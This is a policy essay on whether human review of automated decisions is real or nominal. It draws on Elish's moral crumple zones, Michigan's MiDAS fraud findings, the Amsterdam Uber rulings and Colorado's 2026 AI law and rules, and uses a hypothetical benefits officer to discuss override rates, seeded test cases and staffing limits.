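Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default American answer to the risks of AI in government and warns that it may become "procedural theater". Verfassungsblog (2025) published a similar warning about EU law.

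### The nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) looks more closely at blame through the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot stopped working and the pilots lost its usual protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. The wings met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid and the warning started again.

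American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Elish compares the pilots to a car's crumple zone, which buckles to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had traced the fault by the time the story came out. Elish's cases show how operators can take the blame for a system, but not how often they do. She also accepts that automation has made flying much safer overall.

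Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, but a person can face both. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber's software had disabled the car's own emergency braking. According to JOLT Digest, Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had neglected her job, but people are bad at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours.

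### Should the person who signs be liable?

*AI Liability in Europe* (Botero Arcila, 2023) explains that a victim in the EU must typically prove a loss, someone's fault and a causal link between the two. If Dana's applicant sued for damages, the court would have to decide whose fault the missed payslip was.

In a paper on Spain and France, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta argues that a court should decide this by the reviewer's actual control, not by a signature. According to the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), the court should ask whether the reviewer had the relevant information, understood the system well enough, had a real chance to contradict it, had effective power to intervene, and used that control. Dana is allowed to override the software and can read a payslip, but with seven minutes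 per case she has little real chance to contradict most of its scores.

The applicant would still have to show that poor oversight caused the loss, but nobody can be certain that a careful reviewer would have caught the error. Courts can sometimes compensate people for a lost chance instead. If reviewers who check properly catch four in five misread payslips and reviewers who only glance at the score catch none, the applicant lost an 80% chance of a correct decision and might recover 80% of the missing benefit.

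Dana's lack of control would not automatically make the city or the software company liable either. Under Silva Urdaneta's approach, the court has to find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, which in Dana's case would include whoever set her caseload. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes a broader shift of liability from the people who oversee an AI product to people outside the loop. That would spare Dana, but if the liability fell only on the software company, it would give the city no reason to reduce her caseload. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) asks lawmakers to recognise that reviewers cannot control many failures and to avoid "scapegoating" them. In most legal systems an employer pays for its employees' negligence, so Dana has more to fear from a disciplinary hearing than from a claim for damages.

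Organisations have reason to want a reviewer for their own legal protection. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, which summarises a British legal taskforce's view of how English law applies to AI, lists human oversight among the practical safeguards for liability disputes. Even if Dana catches no errors, the city can use her reviews as evidence that it took care, which supports Green's third premise.

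### What a reviewer can offer besides corrections

Green's second premise has exceptions. Hotline staff in Allegheny County made up for many wrong scores and narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. Even the London police officers probably caught some false face matches.

Lawmakers may also want a person involved for reasons other than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles they might want a human to play. The table shows how each role applies to Dana's office and whether a nominal review could fill it.

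| Role | What Dana would do | Could a nominal review do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Find the misread payslip, or see that a general rule fits one family badly | No |
| Resilience | Decide cases by hand when the software fails | Only if she still knows how |
| Justificatory | Give the applicant reasons | In appearance |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as more than a score | Disputed |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | It provides someone to blame |
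| Stand-in | Show that the city has done something about the risk | Yes |
| Friction | Slow the decisions down | Slightly |
| "Warm body" | Keep her job | Yes |
| Interface | Help applicants deal with the system | No |

Review in name only best serves the purposes that benefit the city or Dana herself. The applicant gains most from having mistakes corrected, getting honest reasons and being heard, all of which require a reviewer who has read the file.

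Protecting dignity is the hardest role to judge. Some people argue that a human decision is more respectful simply because a human made it. On that view, Dana's click on "reject" would be a form of respect even if she never opened the file. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker view more palatable, in which the person matters because she can consider individual circumstances or let the applicant object.

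Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which people considered a legal decision less legitimate the larger the part AI played in it. A reviewer who understands the decision and explains it can make it easier to accept and to challenge. But one who makes up reasons afterwards may also make it easier to accept, which is what Green fears.

Both sides of the debate cite accountability. *Better together*, an article on fairness and the EU AI Act, lists it among the arguments for human oversight, because an AI system has no legal liability but a person can be held responsible. Elish describes the same arrangement from the operator's position. Holding the operator responsible is fair to the extent that they had the time, information and power to decide otherwise.

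### Michigan with and without an investigator

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the MiDAS system to find benefit fraud, in many cases without human involvement. According to Crootof and colleagues, the software sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, accused them of fraud and, if they did not reply, began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. People treated unfairly by an automated system may be left in the same position if a legislature removes the review requirement without replacing it.

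The agency later rechecked 62,784 fraud penalties that nobody had appealed, and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85% of those. The computer had referred the other 22,589 to an investigator, and the agency reversed 44% of those. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

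Involving a person appears to have halved the error rate, but the true effect could be much larger or close to zero. The figures include only people who received a penalty, so they leave out everyone an investigator cleared. Suppose the computer wrongly accused 85 of every 100 people in both groups, and investigators never cleared anyone guilty. The 15 guilty people would then make up 56% of the penalties, so there would be about 27 penalties, 12 of them wrong. The investigators would have caught 73 of the 85 errors, or 86%.

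But the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. If only 44% of the accusations they received were already wrong, the investigators may have caught none of the errors. The figures also don't show how carefully they looked, since an earlier announcement, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), describes "some level of staff involvement". The investigators still missed nearly 10,000 wrongful fraud findings, which supports Green's argument. In August 2015 the agency stopped making automatic findings and had trained staff decide instead.

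### Often failing and having to fail

The second premise is that reviewers cannot do the job, but Green's evidence shows only that they often fail. Many of the experiments tested volunteers who had no case file and no experience of the work. Green also calls how much better-designed oversight could achieve "an open empirical question", and considers it promising to have reviewers decide before they see the system's output.

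Green also has a more general reason for doubt. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that employers automate a task because the machine does it better than a person, and then ask the person to check the machine. If Dana is less accurate than the software, it is hard to see how her review could improve the results.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still improve its decisions if she has information that it lacks. Suppose the software decides 90 of 100 cases correctly and Dana, working alone, would decide 80 correctly. Six of the software's ten errors come from misread payslips. Correcting only those six would raise the total to 96, while replacing every recommendation with her own judgement would lower it to 80. Bainbridge's point is therefore strongest where the reviewer sees only what the machine saw, like the radiologists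 who assessed bone age from a single X-ray. Elsewhere, failure depends on working conditions, which employers can change. Green could fairly reply that few of these policies require employers to do so.

The successes don't generalize easily either. Allegheny's staff had information that the software lacked, and agencies that let researchers study them are probably better run than most. Their results show that review can work, but are weak evidence about an office that allows seven minutes per case. Discretion also had mixed effects on racial disparities, narrowing the gap in Allegheny and widening it in some American courts.

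There is less evidence for the third premise. The Wisconsin case and the Detroit arrest show courts and officials using human oversight as a defence, but they don't show that faulty systems would have stayed out of use without it. Michigan adopted MiDAS and used it to accuse tens of thousands of people with no human involved. Nobody seems to have measured whether oversight rules lead governments to buy worse software.

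This evidence gives legislators good reason to stop treating a reviewer's presence as protection, but not to abolish review. Even Dana's habit of opening only the files with middling scores catches some errors that would otherwise reach applicants. Green does not want to abolish human oversight without replacing it. The legal scholar Orly Lobel goes further and would prohibit people from intervening in some automated decisions, where they would add error and bias. That could make sense where tests show that reviewers do more harm than good, but such tests are rare.

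### Real review, nominal review and none

To decide whether required review does more good than harm, researchers would have to compare the same system with real review, nominal review and no review. Dana's city could randomly assign cases to officers with twenty minutes for each file or to officers working at the usual speed. It could record the software's recommendation before anyone saw it to find out what would happen without review, so no applicant would need to receive an unreviewed decision. Other officers, who did not know which group a case came from, would then read the files and decide the right answer for each.

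This could be a fairly small project. If the software is wrong in 3% of cases and real review catches 80% of those errors, about 500 cases per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between real review and none. Rereading all 1,000 files at twenty minutes each would take one officer just under ten weeks.

The harms that Green describes would be harder to measure. A nominal review changes no decisions, so the error rate is the same as with no review. Researchers could instead look at whether, for example, applicants appeal less because they believe an officer has read their documents, or managers investigate fewer faults in the software. Officers in one building share the same managers, so researchers would have to compare whole offices, preferably over several years.

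No published study appears to have compared all three arrangements. The Allegheny researchers compared staff decisions with what the tool alone would have done, but had no nominal group. Michigan had cases with and without an investigator, but they were different kinds of cases.

### Making the institution prove its case

Green would require the government agency to justify the software in writing before anyone uses it. Some uses would be banned. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is, given the stakes. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the software is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision follows clear rules and the software has passed rigorous, open tests, the software can do most or all of the deciding. In the remaining cases, people should decide unless research shows that the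 software helps them.

An agency that wants people and software to work together would also have to show that they do so effectively. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public, followed by experiments with the professionals who will do the job and monitoring once the system is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments need the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

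Under this scheme, Dana's city would have had to find out before launch that an officer with seven minutes and no file on her screen fails to catch misread payslips. If the city had gone ahead anyway, it could not easily have blamed her. Green would reduce reviewers' share of the blame, without making them immune, if nobody could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

One objection is that the tests may not resemble the work. A city could test rested officers with twenty minutes per case and then give them sixty cases a day. Green's monitoring might reveal this, but by then the city would have bought the software and perhaps cut the staff. Spatola's own research found that people who came to rely on direct answers from an AI got worse at spotting even obvious errors. A short test before launch would miss that decline.

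A council's approval could also give people false reassurance, as a reviewer's signature does. Green admits that public participation in decisions about algorithms "remains an open challenge". People who need housing support may have little time for council meetings, and councillors may not understand the tests they are approving.

The scheme requires proof for new software but not for the existing way of working, so a small city that can't afford the experiments would keep making the mistakes it makes now. A national agency could test a product once for many cities, but it would have to do so at the caseloads those cities use.

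The scheme also offers little to someone whose case goes wrong after the software is approved. Housing support mostly follows fixed rules, so if the software tested well, Green's scheme could let it make most or all of the decision, though Article 22 of the GDPR would restrict that in the EU. An applicant whose payslip the software misread would still need an officer with time to open the file.

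## How can an outsider tell real review from a formality?

A judge or regulator who looks into one of Dana's rejections a year later has the city's records, its description of the procedure and whatever Dana remembers. Courts in Amsterdam and Luxembourg have had to judge human involvement on this kind of evidence, and Colorado has written rules about which evidence should count. None of them asked how many errors the reviewers catch, although an agency could roughly estimate this with about fifty test cases.

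### What persuaded the courts

Drivers from Britain and Portugal sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts over suspected fraud. They argued that the decisions were solely automated, which Article 22 of the GDPR restricts. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków investigated such cases, and that two employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description, which the drivers had not refuted.

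The Amsterdam Court of Appeal was more sceptical in April 2023. Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court concluded that Uber had not shown that the employees' role was more than symbolic. Both courts were judging the same team, but the gaps in the evidence that had hurt the drivers in the first ruling now hurt Uber, which, unlike the drivers, knew how the team worked.

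In a parallel case, Ola, another ride-hailing company, had deducted money from drivers' earnings when its system classified a trip as invalid. This case was simpler because the District Court could conclude from Ola's own explanation that no person took part in the decision.

The EU Court of Justice used a different kind of evidence in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a loan applicant whom a bank then refused. The agency argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The Court rejected that argument for any score on which the lender "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient, and the EU Court could rely on that finding without questioning a loan officer.

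That pattern shows how closely refusals followed low scores, but a careful loan officer might also refuse nearly everyone with a very low score if the score were reliable. The Amsterdam appeal judges looked at the reviewers instead, but this approach could mistake a formality for real review, because well-qualified employees who telephone every driver can still agree with the software every time. Dana's city would do badly on both kinds of evidence, because she rejects nearly everyone with a score above 60 and doesn't contact applicants before she decides.

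### Colorado's definition of meaningful review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services, with some exemptions. It covers public benefits, but its duties fall on "a person doing business in Colorado", and a city might argue that it is not one.

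The Act gives people a right to ask for human review after an adverse decision that software materially influenced. The deployer must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. For the review to be meaningful, the reviewer must also:

- consider "relevant, available primary evidence";
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not "default to the system output"; and
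- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

In Dana's office, the primary evidence would include the payslips. The ban on defaulting to the system's output is unusual because it governs how the reviewer decides, while the EU AI Act calls only for awareness of automation bias. A breach is also hard to prove, because a reviewer who agreed with the last 200 outputs may have accepted them without checking, or may have checked them all and found them correct.

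Deployers have to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". For three years they must keep the records needed to show compliance, but only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), says that until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a violation can be corrected, the company usually gets 60 days to correct it before facing enforcement. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act in its first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

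### When the decision-maker has seen the score

Human involvement also matters before anyone complains, because the Act covers software only if it "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A company whose managers decide for themselves can therefore argue that the Act does not cover its software.

The attorney general's rules, 4 CCR 904-6, address this argument with a presumption. If software produces a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews that output before or during the decision, the rules presume that the output materially influenced the decision. Staney (2026) quotes the text, which the attorney general adopted on 19 November, in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters.

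Under Colorado's rule, the deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the output, and had the authority, the expertise and "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. The EU, UK and Californian provisions set no requirement about time. Colorado's rule doesn't oblige anyone to provide the time, but a company that wants to stay outside the Act has a reason to do so.

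In a hiring example from the rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score, but the company can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's review. The company can't rebut the presumption if the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

Staney reports that these rules were not yet final as of early December and that enforcement is on hold. According to National Law Review, a federal court suspended enforcement on 27 April in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI, at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. The lawsuit challenged the 2024 law, which the legislature has since replaced, making many of xAI's claims moot. Staney nevertheless says the hold still applies and will last until two weeks after the judge rules. The hold delays penalties but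 doesn't change when the duties begin.

### Who reviews, how fast and on what record

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, a first draft from August, sets standards for the review that follows a complaint. The attorney general revised the draft twice before adopting it, so some details may have changed.

Under the August draft, the reviewer should, where feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Upper management must not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. Training must cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the software used, and enough of the subject to recognise when more evidence would help. The reviewer may not use decision-making software for the review.

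The draft defines a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, and lets the reviewer choose the type of review on that basis. In one example, a landlord's software counts old rule violations against a tenant, although an investigation had cleared the tenant of some of them. Rerunning the software wouldn't change the result because it doesn't have that information, so the reviewer has to read the tenant's evidence. The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

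In a weaker example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without reading the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the Act, which requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence. If the credit score was wrong, the review would still confirm the refusal, and the customer would have to find the mistake and use the separate right to correct personal data.

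The deployer must give reasons for the result that refer to the evidence and do more than repeat the software's general logic. It must also record the reviewer's identity, authority, training and access to information about the software, along with the times of the review, the evidence available, the decision and a written justification. A record of the evidence *available* would help Dana's city, since the payslips were always available to her, whether or not she considered them. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed in October, proposes recording what reviewers actually considered.

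The table compares the adopted text with the earlier drafts where both are known.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Text adopted in November |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules presume influence | October: the decision-maker reviewed the output, and it was consistent with the outcome | The deployer reviewed the output before or during the decision |
| Request for human review | August: confirm within 10 days, finish within 45 | The same |
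| Request for more information about the software | August: at once online or by telephone, within 10 business days by post or email | Within 15 days |
| AI assistance in the human review | August: forbidden | Forbidden |
| Disagreement with the software | August: a full reversal indicates meaningful review | A decision against the output helps to rebut the presumption |

The Act itself gives the deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the software's part in it.

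### Objections from both sides

Business groups object most to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argues that the October version confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw says the rule "penalizes accuracy" because a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software would trigger the presumption. Crenshaw wants the attorney general to judge influence directly by the reviewer's authority, expertise and independent work.

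The objection has some force, since a good reviewer of good software will agree with it nearly all the time. The November wording that Staney quotes no longer mentions agreement. This answers the complaint, but not in the way the objectors would want, because the presumption now also covers decisions that go against the score. Still, the presumption only brings the software under the Act, with its notices and review rights, and does not mean that anyone broke the law. Both sides would look at much the same evidence, but they disagree about who loses when there isn't any, as the two Amsterdam courts did. An applicant can't show what a manager read, so it seems fairer to ask the company to show it.

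CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, objected in July that the Act's threshold is far lower than California's. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) also calls the two thresholds "vastly different" and adds that Colorado makes no exception for small organisations.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other groups also complained about the timetable at the public hearing on 26 October. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules. The complaint is reasonable, because the revised draft came out less than three months before the duties begin. The attorney general had promised it by 23 September on the *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, but it came out on 6 October. The attorney general offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations"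 at first, but that offer is not binding.

Crenshaw is less persuasive in arguing that the Act requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the system. The Act also requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output, and a nominal review would fail those two requirements.

Consumer advocates think the rules are too weak. EPIC, a privacy group, called the proposals a positive step in comments filed with two other organisations, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified at the hearing that many of them "will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". That criticism seems to apply to the store-card example and the phrase "commercially reasonable", although under the August draft the deployer must prove that a review would be unreasonable.

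### Overriding for show

Colorado's drafters treated disagreement with the software as a sign of real review in both the August draft and the adopted text. This makes sense for a single decision, because if the software ranked a candidate first and the manager rejected her, the ranking did not dictate the result. The reasoning is weaker when a company uses a few disagreements as evidence about all its other decisions.

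A record of disagreements with the software doesn't prove that reviewers examined the cases. An employer could tell recruiters to choose the second-ranked candidate every so often and keep a file of those cases. Nobody would need to read a work sample, and some first-ranked candidates would miss out on jobs just to improve the company's records. A lender could reverse its refusals whenever the sums were small, which would satisfy the customers who complained but leave the fault in the software for the next applicant. A manager who read everything and agreed with the software would have no disagreements to show.

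The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers override, has the same problem. Suppose three offices each review 1,000 outputs and override 20.

| Office | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful reviewers | 20 | 20 | 2% | 0 |
| Poor software, hurried reviewers | 100 | 20 | 2% | 80 |
| Perfect software, overrides for show | 0 | 0 | 2% | 20 |

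If *e* is the software's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly override, then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The log gives the override rate on the left. An outsider with only the log can't work out any of the three numbers on the right, so it would be a mistake for a regulator to set a target for the override rate, high or low.

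Comparing override rates is more informative than looking at a single rate. If the city distributes cases at random and one officer overrides 5% of 1,000 outputs while another overrides 0.2%, the software can't explain the difference, and at least one of them is getting many cases wrong. If an office's override rate falls from 4% to 1% in the month when its caseload doubles, with no change in the software or the applicants, the reviewers are probably checking less.

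### Time per case and written reasons

A short review time is stronger evidence of a formality than a long one is of real review. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for reviewers to have read the claims. But a file left open for twenty minutes may also go unread, because the reviewer could be answering email.

An average review time can also conceal rushed reviews. Dana could spend seven minutes on each of her 60 cases, or she could read 18 files properly in six hours and click through the other 42 in the remaining hour, at about 86 seconds each. The average is seven minutes either way. An investigator should therefore ask for the time spent on each case, and for how long the file was open rather than the page with the score. A reviewer would find it hard to defend spending two minutes on a forty-page file.

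Written reasons help to show that a review was real if they contain something the reviewer could have found only in the evidence. A reviewer can write "Risk score above threshold" without opening the file, but not "The March payslip shows 1,400 euros, and the software recorded 4,100." An investigator can check thirty such reasons against the files in less time than it would take to decide thirty cases again. Identical sentences in hundreds of cases suggest a formality, though routine cases do have similar reasons.

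This test is weaker than it was a few years ago because a language model with access to the file can now write specific, accurate reasons for a decision that a person made in five seconds. Colorado bans AI assistance in the review after a complaint, but an investigator may find it hard to tell whether a person wrote the reasons. The reasons are still useful to the applicant, who can check them and object.

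### Test cases with known errors

Airports measure their baggage screeners more directly, using a method called threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, and after the screener has decided, a message reveals that the threat was fictional. An office can do the same with a seeded test case, which has a known error and is placed unannounced among the real cases. For Dana, it might be an old application, given a new name and date, in which the software misread a payslip.

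Suppose the city seeds 50 such errors over a few months and its reviewers catch 30. The detection rate is 60%. With only 50 cases, chance could easily have moved the result, and the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percentage points either way.

The city can then estimate how many errors its reviewers missed in real cases. If they made 180 live overrides in the same period, all correct, and caught 60% of the errors, there were about 300 errors (180 / 0.6), of which they missed about 120. If they caught 46% or 74%, the two ends of the margin of error, they missed roughly 210 or 65. The software engineer Harlan Mills proposed the same reasoning in the early 1970s to estimate how many bugs remained in a program.

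The estimate depends on assumptions that the city should check:

- **The live overrides were right.** If 30 of the 180 were mistakes, the reviewers caught 150 real errors, and the estimate falls to 250 errors with 100 missed.
- **The seeded errors are as hard to find as real ones.** If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded errors but only 40% of the real ones, there were 450 real errors and they missed 270.
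- **Reviewers can't recognise the test cases.** A payslip with last year's form number would give the test away.
- **Reviewers work as usual.** A quiet month with extra staff says little about December.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, because people can seed only the kinds of error they already know about. The set should at least include cases where the software failed to flag a problem, such as undeclared income. It also needs cases where the software was right, since a reviewer who overrode everything would otherwise score 100%. If the result is going to a regulator, an outside body should choose the cases, because a city could choose easy ones.

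Test cases are a poor way to judge individuals. If Dana catches three out of five, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. If her job depended on the result, she would also have good reason to hunt for test cases instead of reading applications. The office must also stop each test case before it takes effect, or it will pay housing support to a fictitious applicant.

The city could also test the score's influence by giving two officers the same old file, with a score of 20 on one screen and 82 on the other, and repeating this with forty files. If officers approve 70% of the files with the low score and 65% with the high one, the score has little influence. If they approve 90% and 20%, the score largely determines their decisions. This would answer the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about correlation, because only the score differs between the two copies of each file.

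### Second readers and observers

In a blind second review, another officer decides a random sample of real cases without seeing the score or the first decision, and the city compares the results. The first decision has to be hidden because people who know the first answer tend to confirm it, as some hospital nurses did when asked to double-check a drug.

A second review can reveal errors that nobody thought to seed, but it is slow. Suppose the 180 overrides came from 6,000 cases, and about 120 of the 5,820 outputs that reviewers accepted were wrong. A second officer who reread 200 of the accepted cases, at twenty minutes each, would spend 67 hours and expect to find about four errors. That is too few for a precise estimate, and the total number missed could be anywhere from about 30 to 300. Fifty test cases would take the reviewers less than six hours at Dana's usual pace, though someone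 would have to prepare them. The city could improve the second review by drawing more files from where it suspects trouble, such as Dana's scores above 60, and adjusting the totals for the uneven sampling.

The second officer can be wrong too. Before the city blames Dana for a disagreement, two officers should independently read some files, with enough time and without seeing the score. If they disagree with each other on 6% of the files, then a 6% disagreement rate with Dana isn't evidence that she reviews badly.

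Direct observation costs the most per case and doesn't produce a detection rate, but it can help explain the other results. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeded errors in the morning and 40% after lunch, an observer may find that the scanned documents load slowly in the afternoon and that officers have stopped waiting for them. Colorado's August draft forbids upper management to steer the reviewer, and an observer can also notice pressure that no log would record, such as a manager stopping at Dana's desk to mention the backlog.

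## How could an oversight rule be written so that it holds under pressure?

If an observer reports that officers have stopped waiting for slow documents, the city doesn't have to change anything unless a law obliges it to act. The laws described so far mostly require a capable reviewer but let her employer decide how her working day is organized, so the amount of review done in a busy month depends on the employer's budget. A legislator who wanted stronger protection for review could regulate the reviewer's steps, her working conditions, her results, or the way her employer learns from practice.

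### Steps, conditions, results and learning

| What the rule fixes | Example in Dana's office | Main cost | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | She must open the payslips before deciding | Time spent on easy cases | Opening files without reading them |
| Conditions | She may receive at most 17 cases a day | Salaries | Counting staff who do other work |
| Results | Reviewers must catch 70% of seeded errors | Preparing and running the tests | Choosing easy test cases |
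| Learning | The city must study the work each year and respond | Observers' and managers' time | Filing a report that changes nothing |

Rules that prescribe steps are easy to write, and an inspector can check them from a desk, but they have a poor record. The nurses who scanned copied wristbands had a prescribed procedure, and so did the Ontario operating teams. Such rules fit a view that Hale and Borys describe, in which experts should write rules and workers should obey them.

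A review step is harder to fake if it requires a result that officers can get only by doing the work. Suppose Dana had to type the March income from the payslip into a box before the two buttons became active. She would probably notice the software's misreading within a minute, and a wrong figure would show that she had guessed. But this catches only the errors that the rule's drafter anticipated. Catching a misread tenancy agreement would require another box, and if there were ten boxes, officers would copy the figures from the software's own summary.

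Rules about results leave the office free to choose its methods. Since the early 2000s, English hospitals have had a target to treat, admit or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, found that affected patients waited about twenty minutes less and that deaths among them fell by about 14%, even though doctors also admitted more people to wards, which ends the measured wait. A target can therefore do good even if people partly game it. A detection rate is easier to game than a waiting time, because somebody has to invent the errors to be detected, whereas the hospital target measures how long real patients wait.

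Rules about learning require an organisation to examine its own practice and plan improvements. Several American states, for example, required factories that use toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but most did not require them to carry out the plan. Lori Bennear compared plants across states in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) and found that those with a planning duty cut their toxic releases by more, roughly 30% on her estimate. But a factory saves money when it wastes less of an expensive chemical, whereas a city that finds its reviewers overloaded has to spend money to fix the problem, so the city has more reason not to carry out its plan.

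### Nurses in California

The best-known rule about staffing conditions is California's limit on patients per hospital nurse. The legislature passed it in 1999, and the ratios took effect in January 2004. A nurse may have at most two patients in intensive care and four in an emergency department. On general medical and surgical wards, the limit was six at first and has been five since 2005. The ratios apply at all times, including meal breaks. Hospitals challenged this requirement in court and lost. Without it, a ward could meet the ratio on average and still leave one nurse with ten patients over lunch.

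Linda Aiken and colleagues surveyed 22,336 nurses in California, New Jersey and Pennsylvania for *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (2010). On medical and surgical wards, Californian nurses had about two fewer patients each than those in the other two states. The researchers estimated that with California's ratios, New Jersey would have had 13.9% fewer deaths among surgical patients and Pennsylvania 10.6% fewer. These projections are based on differences between hospitals, and better-staffed hospitals may be better in other ways.

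Andrew Cook and colleagues (2012) made a stricter comparison, between Californian hospitals that the law forced to hire and those that already complied. The first group took on more nurses per patient but did not improve relative to the second on the study's two measures of patient safety. Results from Queensland, Australia, are more encouraging. The state introduced ratios in 27 hospitals in 2016, and Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared them with 28 hospitals outside the law. The odds of dying within thirty days fell by about 11% in the hospitals with ratios and did not fall in the others. The savings from shorter stays and fewer readmissions were about twice the cost of the extra nurses.

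Nurse-to-patient ratios clearly change staffing, and they probably save lives, though the evidence for that is less consistent. They may also affect whether nurses follow procedures. In the Dutch barcode study, workarounds were much more common on wards where each nurse had six or more patients, a threshold just above California's present limit.

McHugh and colleagues found in an earlier study that the skill level of the workforce did not fall under the ratios, although critics had expected hospitals to meet them with less qualified nurses. A fixed ratio is still a weak measure of workload, because five very sick patients need more care than five who are nearly well. California therefore also requires hospitals to add nurses when patients are sicker. A cap on Dana's cases would have the same weakness if one week's files were twice as thick as the previous week's.

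The hardest test came in December 2020, when Covid patients filled the intensive care wards. The state let hospitals apply for temporary waivers that raised the limits from two patients per nurse to three in intensive care and from five to seven on general wards. There weren't enough nurses to meet the usual limits, but hospitals still had to ask before exceeding them, and the state had to decide publicly how far to relax them. Dana's caseload, by contrast, could go up without anyone having to ask for permission.

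### Truck drivers and the electronic log

American truck drivers may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day and must then take at least 10 hours off, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). The limits are meant to prevent fatigue, which by one estimate plays a part in up to 20% of crashes involving large trucks and buses. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, which were easy to falsify. From 18 December 2017, the government required nearly all drivers to use an electronic logging device. The government had predicted that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

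Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller analysed inspection and crash data and report in MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that compliance improved. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of independent drivers who owned their trucks. The share fell to 8.0% under light enforcement and to 6.0% after strict enforcement began in April 2018.

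Crashes did not fall. Independent drivers had 11.6% more crashes per week in 2018 than in the same months of 2017, while large companies, most of which already used the devices, had slightly fewer. Inspectors also recorded more speeding and other unsafe driving by the independents, 356 violations a week instead of 248. The researchers' explanation is that most of these drivers are paid by the amount they deliver, so they drove faster when they had fewer hours to drive.

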